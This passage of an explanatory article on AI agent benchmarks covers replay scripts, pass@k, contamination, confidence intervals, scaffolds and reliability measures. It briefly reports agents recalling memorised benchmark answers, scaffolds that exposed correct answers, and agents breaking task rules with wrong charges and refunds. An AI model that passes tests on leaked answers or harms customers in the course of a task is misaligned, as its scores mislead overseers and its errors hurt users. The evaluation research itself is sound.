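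The researchers then gave the emulator a 25% chance at each step of ignoring the new action and repeating the previous one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Starting each game from a randomly chosen position was less effective. Programs like the Brute still did well because everything after the start remained predictable.

### A script that never looks at the screen

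D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried the same trick on current agent benchmarks in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. For each task, they saved the clicks, taps and keystrokes from a leading model's successful run. A script of about one megabyte then replayed these actions in order, without any input from the screen.

| Test | Model that supplied the recordings | Model's score | Script's score |
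|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (tasks on an Android phone) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone tasks that vary) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The MobileWorld figures cover only 96 of its 201 tasks. The researchers left out the others because they lacked access to outside services, couldn't run some of the apps reliably or found the tasks broken.

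The experiment by D'Oro and colleagues shows that you can't tell from an OSWorld score whether an agent reads the screen or has seen a successful run. A reader who knows only the score has to trust that no such runs were in the model's training data. D'Oro and colleagues also conclude that static benchmarks largely measure whether the correct sequence of actions is known. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the sequences before the script could copy them, and nothing suggests that it had memorized them.

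### Why the script's score equals pass@k

The script can beat the model it copies because it needs only one success per task, however many attempts the model took to get it. A common measure called pass@k is the chance of at least one such success in k attempts at a task, averaged over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

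pass@k for the task = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Now suppose that someone records k attempts and gives the script one successful run to replay, if there is one. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is again 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the environment always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, the replay is certain to work. The script's chance of passing the task therefore equals the agent's pass@k, and the averages over all tasks are equal too.

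Here is the calculation for a test with three tasks:

| Task | Chance on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in five |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 1 − 0.1⁵ ≈ 1.00 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The agent scores 53% on average, but a script with recordings from five attempts at each task has an expected score of 88%. With 20 attempts at each task, that rises to 99.6%. As long as the agent has some chance of success on every task, the script's expected score approaches 100% as more recordings are added.

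The script gains nothing on tasks that the agent always passes or always fails. This may be why it beat Claude Opus 4.6 by only half a point, or about two tasks, on OSWorld. Real benchmarks also deviate a little from the theory, since a slow-loading window can spoil a recording.

D'Oro and colleagues use the result to argue against reporting pass@k for agents at all. The measure comes from tests of code generation, where a model can write ten programs, run each one and keep the one that works. But an agent's failed attempts have consequences. If a customer service agent refunds the wrong order four times and the right one on the fifth attempt, its pass@5 is perfect, but the company has four mistakes to undo. Kapoor and colleagues nonetheless recommend reporting pass@k for large k alongside demonstrations of an agent's best performance. The two positions are compatible, because pass@k can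 be useful for showing what is possible with many attempts, as long as nobody reads it as the success rate of a single attempt.

### PRISM and DigiWorld

To prevent replay and several other faults, D'Oro and colleagues propose five design principles, which they abbreviate as PRISM:

- **Privileged verification:** the grader checks the application's internal data as far as possible, instead of relying on screenshots or an LLM judge.
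- **Realistic environments:** the applications look and work like real ones.
- **Integrity-checked configurations:** a program confirms in advance that every version of a task is possible, fits the data and isn't already complete at the start.
- **Sandboxed execution:** the environment depends on nothing outside it and can return exactly to any chosen starting state.
- **Multifactorial variability:** several features, such as the data and the appearance, vary independently.

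None of the ten existing benchmarks they rated meets all five criteria. OSWorld gets full marks for verification, realism and sandboxing, partial credit for integrity, and none for variability, because each of its tasks has one fixed start. The sandboxing mark is generous, since some tasks depend on live internet data.

DigiWorld is the team's own attempt to meet all five. It consists of 15 Android apps built for the test, including a bank, an online shop, an email program and a smart-home controller. One task template is to send a certain amount of money to a certain person. DigiWorld can vary four things about it:

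- the details of the request, such as 50 dollars to Alice or 200 dollars to Bob
- the data in the app, with about ten versions (one user might have three contacts and another 50)
- the appearance, with about ten combinations of colors, fonts and layout density
- the screen on which the agent starts, also with about ten versions

The 387 templates have more than 3.2 million valid combinations. That is far too many to check by hand, so a program excludes invalid ones, such as those where the user's balance is too low for the transfer. Evaluators test each agent on a random sample of the valid combinations.

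The script's remaining 6.9% came from simple navigation, such as logging out, where the right button is in the same place in every version. The script failed almost every task that required searching or filtering.

Variation also shows how unstable a real agent's performance is. Claude's success rate moved up or down by an average of 16 percentage points when only the visual theme changed, and by 17 points when only the data changed. Some of this is luck, since an agent doesn't always act the same way on an identical screen. The same paper's confidence intervals are meant to account for that.

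### What variation does not cure

DigiWorld always uses the same 15 apps. An agent trained in them could learn where the transfer button is in the banking app under all ten themes and still not know how to navigate another bank's app.

Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, measured how much the choice of app matters. They started from AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark that randomizes names, phone numbers and dates. Recent agents score over 90% on it. They kept the goal of each task, such as setting an alarm for 6 p.m., and changed only the app. Their test has 100 task templates and 52 apps, 11 from AndroidWorld and 41 new. A person confirmed that the task in every pairing could be done with the same basic actions the agent has.

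Eleven agents that worked from the instruction alone, without a separate model to locate buttons, averaged 38.7% in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Giving agents a list of intermediate goals raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app but lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five, so it didn't close the gap. Tran and colleagues suggest that agents can learn from such a list what to do but not where to find each control.

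Memory of AndroidWorld's particular tasks can't be the main reason for the drop. The researchers wrote 52 of the templates themselves, and on these the 13 agents in the study lost an average of 13.8 points, compared with 13.3 on AndroidWorld's own tasks. The agents may have been more familiar with the original apps, or those apps may be easier to use. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that success in one calendar app is weak evidence of success in another.

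### Learning the task or learning the interface

An agent can also memorize which words usually come next in an environment, which is more general than memorizing a sequence of clicks. This might happen in trajectory-SFT (supervised fine-tuning), a common training method in which a weaker model learns to imitate the recorded trajectories of a strong model completing tasks in the environment. The weaker model would score the same whether it had learned what each action does or only these word patterns.

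*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT?* separates remembering from understanding by renaming the actions. The researchers altered 16 environments from AgentBench and a similar collection, AgentGym. In one version they replaced each action's name with a synonym, such as "press" for "click", and in another they used meaningless symbols. The prompt still explained every action, and the tasks and the environment's behavior stayed the same. An agent that understands the explanations should do about as well as before.

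AgentBench's shopping environment had the clearest results. The AgentLM models in the table are versions of Llama 2 that another team trained on trajectories from AgentBench's environments. The GPT models are not publicly known to have had such training.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
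| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

AgentLM-14B appears to shop better than any of the GPT models with the original names, but it can hardly shop at all with synonyms. The synonym result is better evidence of imitation than the symbol result, because GPT-5-mini's performance also collapsed with symbols, so symbols must cause some difficulty unrelated to imitation.

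The trajectories show how such failures happen. In AgentGym's version of the shop, a trained agent kept writing "click" even though the environment listed only "find" and "press" as valid actions. In the household environment, another kept writing "go to" after the action was renamed "navigate to", despite repeated error messages. Untrained agents almost never made this mistake.

To measure directly how much agents preferred the old names, the researchers offered each action under both names at once. For every task they computed (uses of the old name + 1) ÷ (uses of the new name + 1), then took the geometric mean across tasks. A value of 1 means no preference. In the household environment, GPT-3.5 got 0.96 and AgentLM-70B got 9.91. But AgentLM-70B got 0.93 in the shop, where it lost nearly all its points, so a preference for old names doesn't explain every loss.

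Nor does imitation always teach only the interface. The researchers also trained newer models on AgentGym's trajectories, with very different results by environment:

- **Shopping:** training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 9.6 to 88.9. With renamed actions it still averaged 82.9, so nearly all of the gain survived.
- **Science experiments:** Qwen3-8B gained 26 points with the original names but only about 10 with the new ones.
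- **Household:** Qwen3-8B rose from 46 to 51 with the original names. With the new names, the trained model averaged 37 and the untrained one 49.5, so training had made it worse.

The original score can also mislead developers during training. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on AgentBench trajectories, its database score at first rose with the original names but fell with the new ones. The score with the new names recovered after more training. A developer who stopped early because the original score had improved would have kept a model that was more sensitive to renaming.

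### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that a model saw a test's tasks, answers or close copies of them during training. It can happen by accident, because language models learn from huge collections of public text and many benchmarks are public. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs from open-source software. The original fixes are on the internet, along with years of discussion about them.

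OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as connected reasons for dropping the benchmark. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, a change to Django, the tests require a new parameter called "edit_only". This parameter isn't in the task description, so a programmer working only from the description would have had little chance of choosing that name. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that the parameter had probably been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2.

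OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 knew the answers and had 15 turns to find out what each model remembered, while another model judged how much each one revealed. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the repair with the correct line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

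These examples prove that models were exposed to the test, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points that exposure added. A model that can recite a repair under persistent questioning may not use it when working on the task. The claim that improvements on the test "no longer reflect" real ability is therefore stronger than the evidence, although success on the 31 near-impossible tasks is hard to explain without exposure.

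OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its tasks showed fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, but others require details missing from the description, and a model can pass those only by guessing well or remembering the answer.

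Other closed environments are similarly exposed. AgentBench's test tasks are public, and so are trajectories from OSWorld and WebArena. A successful trajectory in the training data would give a model what D'Oro and colleagues gave their script. Benchmark developers can reduce the risk by keeping tasks private, protecting files with passwords, or adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets others find the file in training data and remove it.

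They can also measure how closely their training tasks resemble a test. *OpenMobile-2* (2026), a project to train phone agents, compared 2,475 training tasks with its own benchmark. Of these, 6.1% had a similarity score above 0.7, and none scored above 0.9. This check can rule out near-copies, but two differently worded tasks may still use the same app in the same way.

### Training in an environment like the test

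A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without training it on any of the test tasks. Reinforcement learning requires tasks with a clear goal and an automatic score, and closed benchmarks are made up of such tasks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for training. They argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for.

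Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how much of such training carries over to other environments. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in one environment at a time and tested it in all five.

| Training environment | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 15.3 | 87.9 | +6.3 |
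| ALFWorld (household) | 13.2 | 91.8 | +4.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 14.5 | 73.9 | −0.7 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 23.7 | 41.8 | +4.7 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 61.8 | 86.6 | +1.4 |

When Xi and colleagues trained a larger version of the model only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose by 60.1 points, so it had not just memorized the training tasks. It had learned to use the shop, but this helped little in other environments. Testing it only on held-out tasks from the same shop would therefore have made the training look far more useful than it was. Training in several environments, together or one after another, gave better overall results. Both models are small by current standards, so larger ones may carry over more of what they learn to other environments.

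### Practice can also build skill

Practicing in a familiar environment is legitimate, just as it is for people learning to drive on a familiar route. If an agent gets better at looking up records, checking rules and correcting its own mistakes, it should also do better in environments it has never seen. Several developers have found that it does.

The data company Surge AI built a simulated computer parts retailer with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer support tasks at this retailer. The model's pass rate on 150 new tasks there rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its score also rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon.

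The Toolathlon result is more telling because its 108 tasks, which involve 32 programs, include jobs such as grading coursework and managing servers that have little in common with selling computer parts. The share of tasks that the model completed in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. However, Surge AI sells training environments of this kind, and Mehta and colleagues didn't train a comparison model in a less realistic one. Their evidence supports the claim that the training helped, but not their explanation that it helped because of the environment's quality.

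In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used an automated system to generate 1,827 environments, such as a travel database with tools for looking up hotels and restaurants. Reinforcement learning in these environments alone improved the model's scores on τ²-bench and two other tests of tool use. A version trained with reinforcement learning only in coding and search did not improve on these tests. DeepSeek reports that the tests' environments and tools did not appear in the reinforcement learning. Similarly, in *Rufus-Air* (2026), training with synthetic tools added 9.8 points on τ²-bench's shop tasks and 7.8 on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use.

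The gains still tend to be larger when the test resembles the training. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a model trained on synthetic websites improved on three outside benchmarks, but it improved most on WebShop and MiniWoB++, the two whose structure was closest to the training sites. These studies are good evidence that such training teaches more than the test. But they all measure transfer from one closed environment to another, so they don't show how much of the skill carries over to an actual workplace.

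Realism may matter less than expected when training agents for unfamiliar environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study from Meta, found that training transferred best from environments that gave the agent a lot of information to process and required long plans. Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, prepared agents for simulated science experiments better than ALFWorld's more realistic household did. The study also recommends making small random changes to what the agent observes during training, because this improved its results in unfamiliar environments.

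## How much do chance, scaffold and budget move a score?

A published score usually comes from one sample of tasks, one scaffold and one spending limit. Even with a perfect grader and no contamination, the same model could have scored quite differently under different ones.

### The margin of error on one score

In AgentBench's household environment, gpt-4 completed 39 of 50 tasks, or 78%. If those 50 tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, its success rate on the whole pool could be somewhat higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of such samples.

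The textbook method, called the Wald interval, fails with small samples. If an agent succeeds in three attempts out of three, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, as if three attempts had settled the matter. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For gpt-4's result on the household tasks, p = 0.78 and n = 50, so z²/n is about 0.077. The centre is 0.818 ÷ 1.077 = 0.760 and the half-width is 0.112, which gives an interval of roughly 65% to 87%. The agent's true failure rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about one task in eight to about one in three. For three successes in three attempts, the Wilson interval is 44% to 100%.

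Halving a score's margin of error takes about four times as many tasks. Even with WebArena's 812 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of about 3.4 points either way.

### Tasks that fail together

The Wilson formula assumes that attempts are independent, but tasks within one application are not, because they share menus, screens and routes through the program. An agent that can't use a shop's search box will fail every task that starts with a search.

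WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so their results may not be independent. If all the tasks from a template succeeded or failed together, the test would have about 241 independent results, and the margin of error on a score of 50% would be 6.3 points instead of 3.4. Tasks from one template don't always share an outcome, so the real margin is probably between the two.

A bootstrap estimates the margin from the results themselves. A program draws results at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new set as large as the original. It scores this set and repeats the process, typically a thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these scores.

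D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap for DigiWorld, their benchmark of 15 phone apps. Within each app, the bootstrap draws task templates, then versions of each template (with different data or colors, for example), and then runs of each version. One draw might include the money transfer task twice and leave out the balance check and all its runs. The resulting interval therefore reflects chance in the choice of tasks as well as in the runs.

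The final score is the average of the 15 app averages, so the music app with 14 templates counts as much as the e-commerce app with 58. Because the program never resamples the apps, the interval covers new tasks in the same 15 apps but not tasks in other apps.

### How far ordinary intervals fall short

To check these methods, D'Oro and colleagues simulated benchmarks with true success rates they had set, and modelled the variation on DigiWorld. For a single version of a task with three runs, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time. The Wald interval has zero width when all runs succeed or all fail, as happened for most versions. The 95% Wilson interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time.

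The researchers then simulated whole benchmarks with 15 apps, eight templates per app, 27 versions per template and three runs per version. When the bootstrap resampled only the runs, its intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the versions as well raised this to 56%, and adding the templates raised it to 95%.

The 17% depends on how much tasks differ in difficulty. In another simulation, where the tasks within an app were much more alike, the intervals from redrawing only the runs contained the true score 60% of the time. Those from the full method contained it every time, so they were wider than necessary. But real tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and an interval that is too narrow is more harmful than one that is too wide, because it makes a lucky result look like a better model.

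On DigiWorld, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped broadly, while GPT-5.4 was clearly behind. In three of the apps, Wald intervals indicated a winner between Claude and Gemini, although the ranking was too uncertain to rely on. D'Oro and colleagues estimate that using the hierarchical bootstrap would reduce the expected loss of choosing the wrong model for an app from 9.8% to 6.0%.

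### What an average hides

Two agents with the same success rate can behave very differently, and reporting a margin of error doesn't help with this problem. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50%, as does an agent that solves every task half the time.

The measure pass^k, which Yao and colleagues used for τ-bench, separates them. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt,

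pass^k for the task = pᵏ

| Agent | Average success rate | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4% | 1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 99.6% |

The last column gives the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, which reverses the ranking of the two agents. The second agent suits a programmer who can keep the best of eight attempts. The first is better for an airline's service desk, where eight customers with the same problem should get the same answer. The airline can find out which requests that agent handles and send the others to a person.

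A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that it is weak, because an agent that fails every task also scores zero. Researchers need other measures to study reliability separately from accuracy.

### Reliability and accuracy since 2024

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve such measures under four headings, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

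| Dimension | Procedure | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Agreement between outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Cause tool errors, change data formats or reword the request | Accuracy under each of the three changes ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, from 0 to 100 | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
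| Safety | Have GPT-4o check the record for broken rules | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of the violations |

Outcome agreement for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures in five runs give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent reported higher confidence on a task it solved than on one it failed. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that reports 90% confidence and fails gets 0.19 for that task.

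The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide catastrophic damage by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors. The study set the temperature to 0 where a model allowed it, as AgentBench does. Results can still differ between runs because the load on a provider's servers affects rounding in the model's calculations.

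Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but reliability rose only a little, with a moderate improvement on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, lists 15 models whose accuracy on the two tests combined ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5's consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* page.

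Several of the individual results are more useful than the overall score:

- Agents mostly coped with failed tools and changed data formats, but rewording a request lowered the accuracy of many models.
- They chose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order.
- Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better. On τ-bench, though, most models' confidence still gave almost no indication of which tasks they had failed.
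- Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to approach a task.
- The most recent models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The comparison between reliability and accuracy depends partly on how the researchers built the reliability score. Robustness makes up a third of it, and every model scored at least 0.84 on robustness, so that third had little room to rise. An agent also gets full marks for consistency on tasks it always fails. On Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* page, a model with 25.7% accuracy has the same reliability, 0.82, as one with 76.2%. A measure independent of accuracy should allow this, but few people would call the less accurate model reliable in the ordinary sense.

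The formula for agreement between outcomes has also changed. The preprint counted any task with mixed results as zero, and scores ranged from 30% to 75%. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the corrected scores range from 55% to 87%. The agents were therefore more consistent than first reported, although the general trend held.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% reliability will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. In reply to the objection that reliability stops mattering once accuracy is high enough, they say that an agent working alone where mistakes are serious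 would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

The evidence for the trend is good for these two tests, but 26 airline tasks are few, and each test used only one scaffold.

### The same model with two scaffolds

The largest recent example of a scaffold effect is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two of its own scaffolds.

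The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and carries over only the model's own notes from one turn to the next. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The table shows the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the cost of each evaluation to the nearest thousand dollars.

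| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

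The best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both use maximum effort. The effort setting hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter, while scores with the standard scaffold ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting, and it used 49% fewer tokens on games that Astra solved with both scaffolds.

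The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with another company's model, because ARC Prize can give both models the same scaffold. The 99.9%, which comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, is a better guide to what developers can get from Astra, since they can use OpenAI's features too. It isn't comparable to a competitor's score with the standard scaffold, because the competitor's model ran without its provider's memory features.

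A shared scaffold may not be equally fair to every model. A model that works best when it can return to its earlier reasoning may lose more from the standard scaffold than one that takes good notes. A different scaffold could therefore reverse the ranking.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models of that year through nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs. On Online Mind2Web, a test on live websites, the better scaffold depended on which company made the model. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

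They also built a general-purpose scaffold and compared it with scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark. The specialized scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general one was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

Scaffolds can also expose answers to agents. HAL's team found that a scaffold in τ-bench's official software included test tasks among its worked examples, and they discarded the results after paying for the runs. Princeton later found that its own GAIA scaffold gave agents access to a folder containing the correct answers.

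### Steps, tokens and money

A scaffold's limits are part of the test. On OSWorld, for example, Claude Fable 5 was allowed many more steps than the models tested at launch. The amount of work done in a step also varies. One agent may use a step for a single click, while another uses it to run a script that edits a whole spreadsheet.

Counting tokens comes closer to measuring effort, but a token limit puts agents that write long plans at a disadvantage. On GAIA's harder questions, Rabanser and colleagues saw Gemini and many Claude models take many more actions, which suggests that these models increase their effort when a task is difficult. A tight limit would hurt them most. Token use also varied considerably between runs of the same task, so an agent may finish within the limit on one attempt and run out on the next.

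More reasoning effort doesn't reliably raise a score. HAL compared 36 pairs of runs that differed only in reasoning effort, and in 21 of them the higher effort left the score unchanged or lowered it. Astra's results with the standard scaffold show that effort can matter a great deal, so its effect evidently depends on the model, the task and the scaffold.

Princeton researchers had already argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that agent benchmarks fell far short of measuring what matters in practice. HAL addresses part of that gap by plotting accuracy against cost. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model, or mixture of models, offers higher accuracy for the same cost. The most expensive model tested was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost less than a hundredth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.1, was on it in seven. But a very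 cheap model can reach the frontier with a low score, so being on it doesn't mean a model is good enough for the job.

Ranking agents by accuracy can hide large differences in cost, as two of HAL's comparisons show. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 to run and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, but their scores differed by only two percentage points. On a test with a few hundred tasks, chance alone can easily produce a two-point gap.

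Prices also change. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release, which makes older cost figures misleading. Token counts aren't affected by price changes, and they can lead to a different conclusion. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in dollars, but in three when it was measured in tokens.

Cost also limits how precisely anyone can measure an agent. HAL's evaluations cost about $40,000 in total, and the team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because it would have cost around $20,000 more. Running each task five times to measure consistency multiplies the cost by five. For DigiWorld, D'Oro and colleagues give 7,740 runs per model as a practical number. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between running more tasks, which narrows the margin of error on the average score, and running each task more times,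 which shows whether the agent is consistent.

### What a score report has to state

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that evaluators must first decide what they are comparing. In their motor racing analogy, a test bench compares engines, while a lap time also depends on the car, driver, tires and strategy. To compare models, evaluators must give them all the same scaffold and limits. When they compare complete agents, each developer can choose the scaffold, and a better scaffold counts as a real advance, but the result doesn't show whose model is better.

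Readers can tell which kind of comparison a score allows if the report states:

- whether the score is for a model or for a complete agent
- the exact model, its reasoning setting, the provider and the date, since HAL's team found that some providers replace a model without changing its name
- the version of the benchmark, which tasks the agent attempted and how the grader worked
- the scaffold, including its prompts, tools, memory, and rules for repairing or retrying a faulty action
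- the limits on steps, tokens and time, and the tokens and money actually spent
- the number of attempts per task, whether the score is an average, pass@k or pass^k, and a confidence interval with the method used to calculate it
- how many runs ended because of an outside failure, such as a provider's content filter blocking a request

The two highest OSWorld-Verified scores from August 2026 were 90.2% for Intelligence-Indeed Agent and 86.0% for Claude Fable 5. Intelligence-Indeed Agent is an agent framework, so its lead isn't evidence of a better underlying model. The lead could also be due to chance. If both systems attempted the usual 361 tasks once, the 4.2-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, even when the tasks are treated as independent. Comparing the systems task by task could narrow that margin, but only if both developers publish which tasks their system solved.

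## What do tests on the live web measure that closed environments do not?

A closed environment contains only what its builders chose to copy. On the live web, an agent must handle whatever it finds, including systems that websites use to block bots. Live-web tests can therefore expose weaknesses that would not appear in a copy, but they make it harder to tell why an agent failed.

### The main tests

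In GAIA, AssistantBench and BrowseComp, the agent answers questions, and the grader compares its answers with reference answers. For *AssistantBench* (2024), 18 participants shared their own recent searches that had taken a few minutes of browsing, and crowdworkers added time-consuming ones from their fields of expertise. In one example, the agent has to find nearby gyms on a map and then check the schedule on each gym's website. BrowseComp's questions set several conditions that the answer must meet, and *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can need hours of browsing to answer one.

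WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and ClawBench have agents operate particular websites. WebVoyager's tasks mostly involve finding information, such as a vegetarian lasagna recipe rated at least four stars. Some results cover only 300 of its 643 tasks. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web as a harder and more varied alternative. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the agent must submit something, such as an order, a booking or a job application.

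| Test | Tasks | Grader | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (2023) | Questions that need browsing, files and code | Reference answer | History: about 15% (GPT-4 with plugins), 92% (people). At least 76.2% in Princeton's 2026 tests |
| AssistantBench (2024) | 214 time-consuming searches | Word overlap with a reference answer | – |
| WebVoyager (2024) | 643 tasks on 15 sites | LLM judge, people or both | History: 57% at launch. Developers' claims had reached 90.5% by 2025 |
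| Online-Mind2Web (2025) | 300 tasks on 136 sites | People or an LLM judge | 61.3% (OpenAI's Operator, 2025) |
| BrowseComp (2025) | Questions with hard-to-find answers | Reference answer | 0.6% (GPT-4o), 51.5% (OpenAI's Deep Research), both 2025 |
| ClawBench (2026) | 153 tasks on 144 sites | LLM judge | 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, April 2026) |

The early figures for GAIA and BrowseComp come from a summary by Yuan and colleagues. Even the 2025 scores are a poor guide to current agents, and Anthropic has since replaced the model that led on ClawBench.

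### What live sites add

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lists features of real sites that copies often lack, including elaborate calendar widgets, pages that load more content as the visitor scrolls, and content embedded from elsewhere. A site can also change with the visitor's location. For example, ESPN's home page may show or hide ice hockey, and visitors in the European Union may have to answer a cookie notice first.

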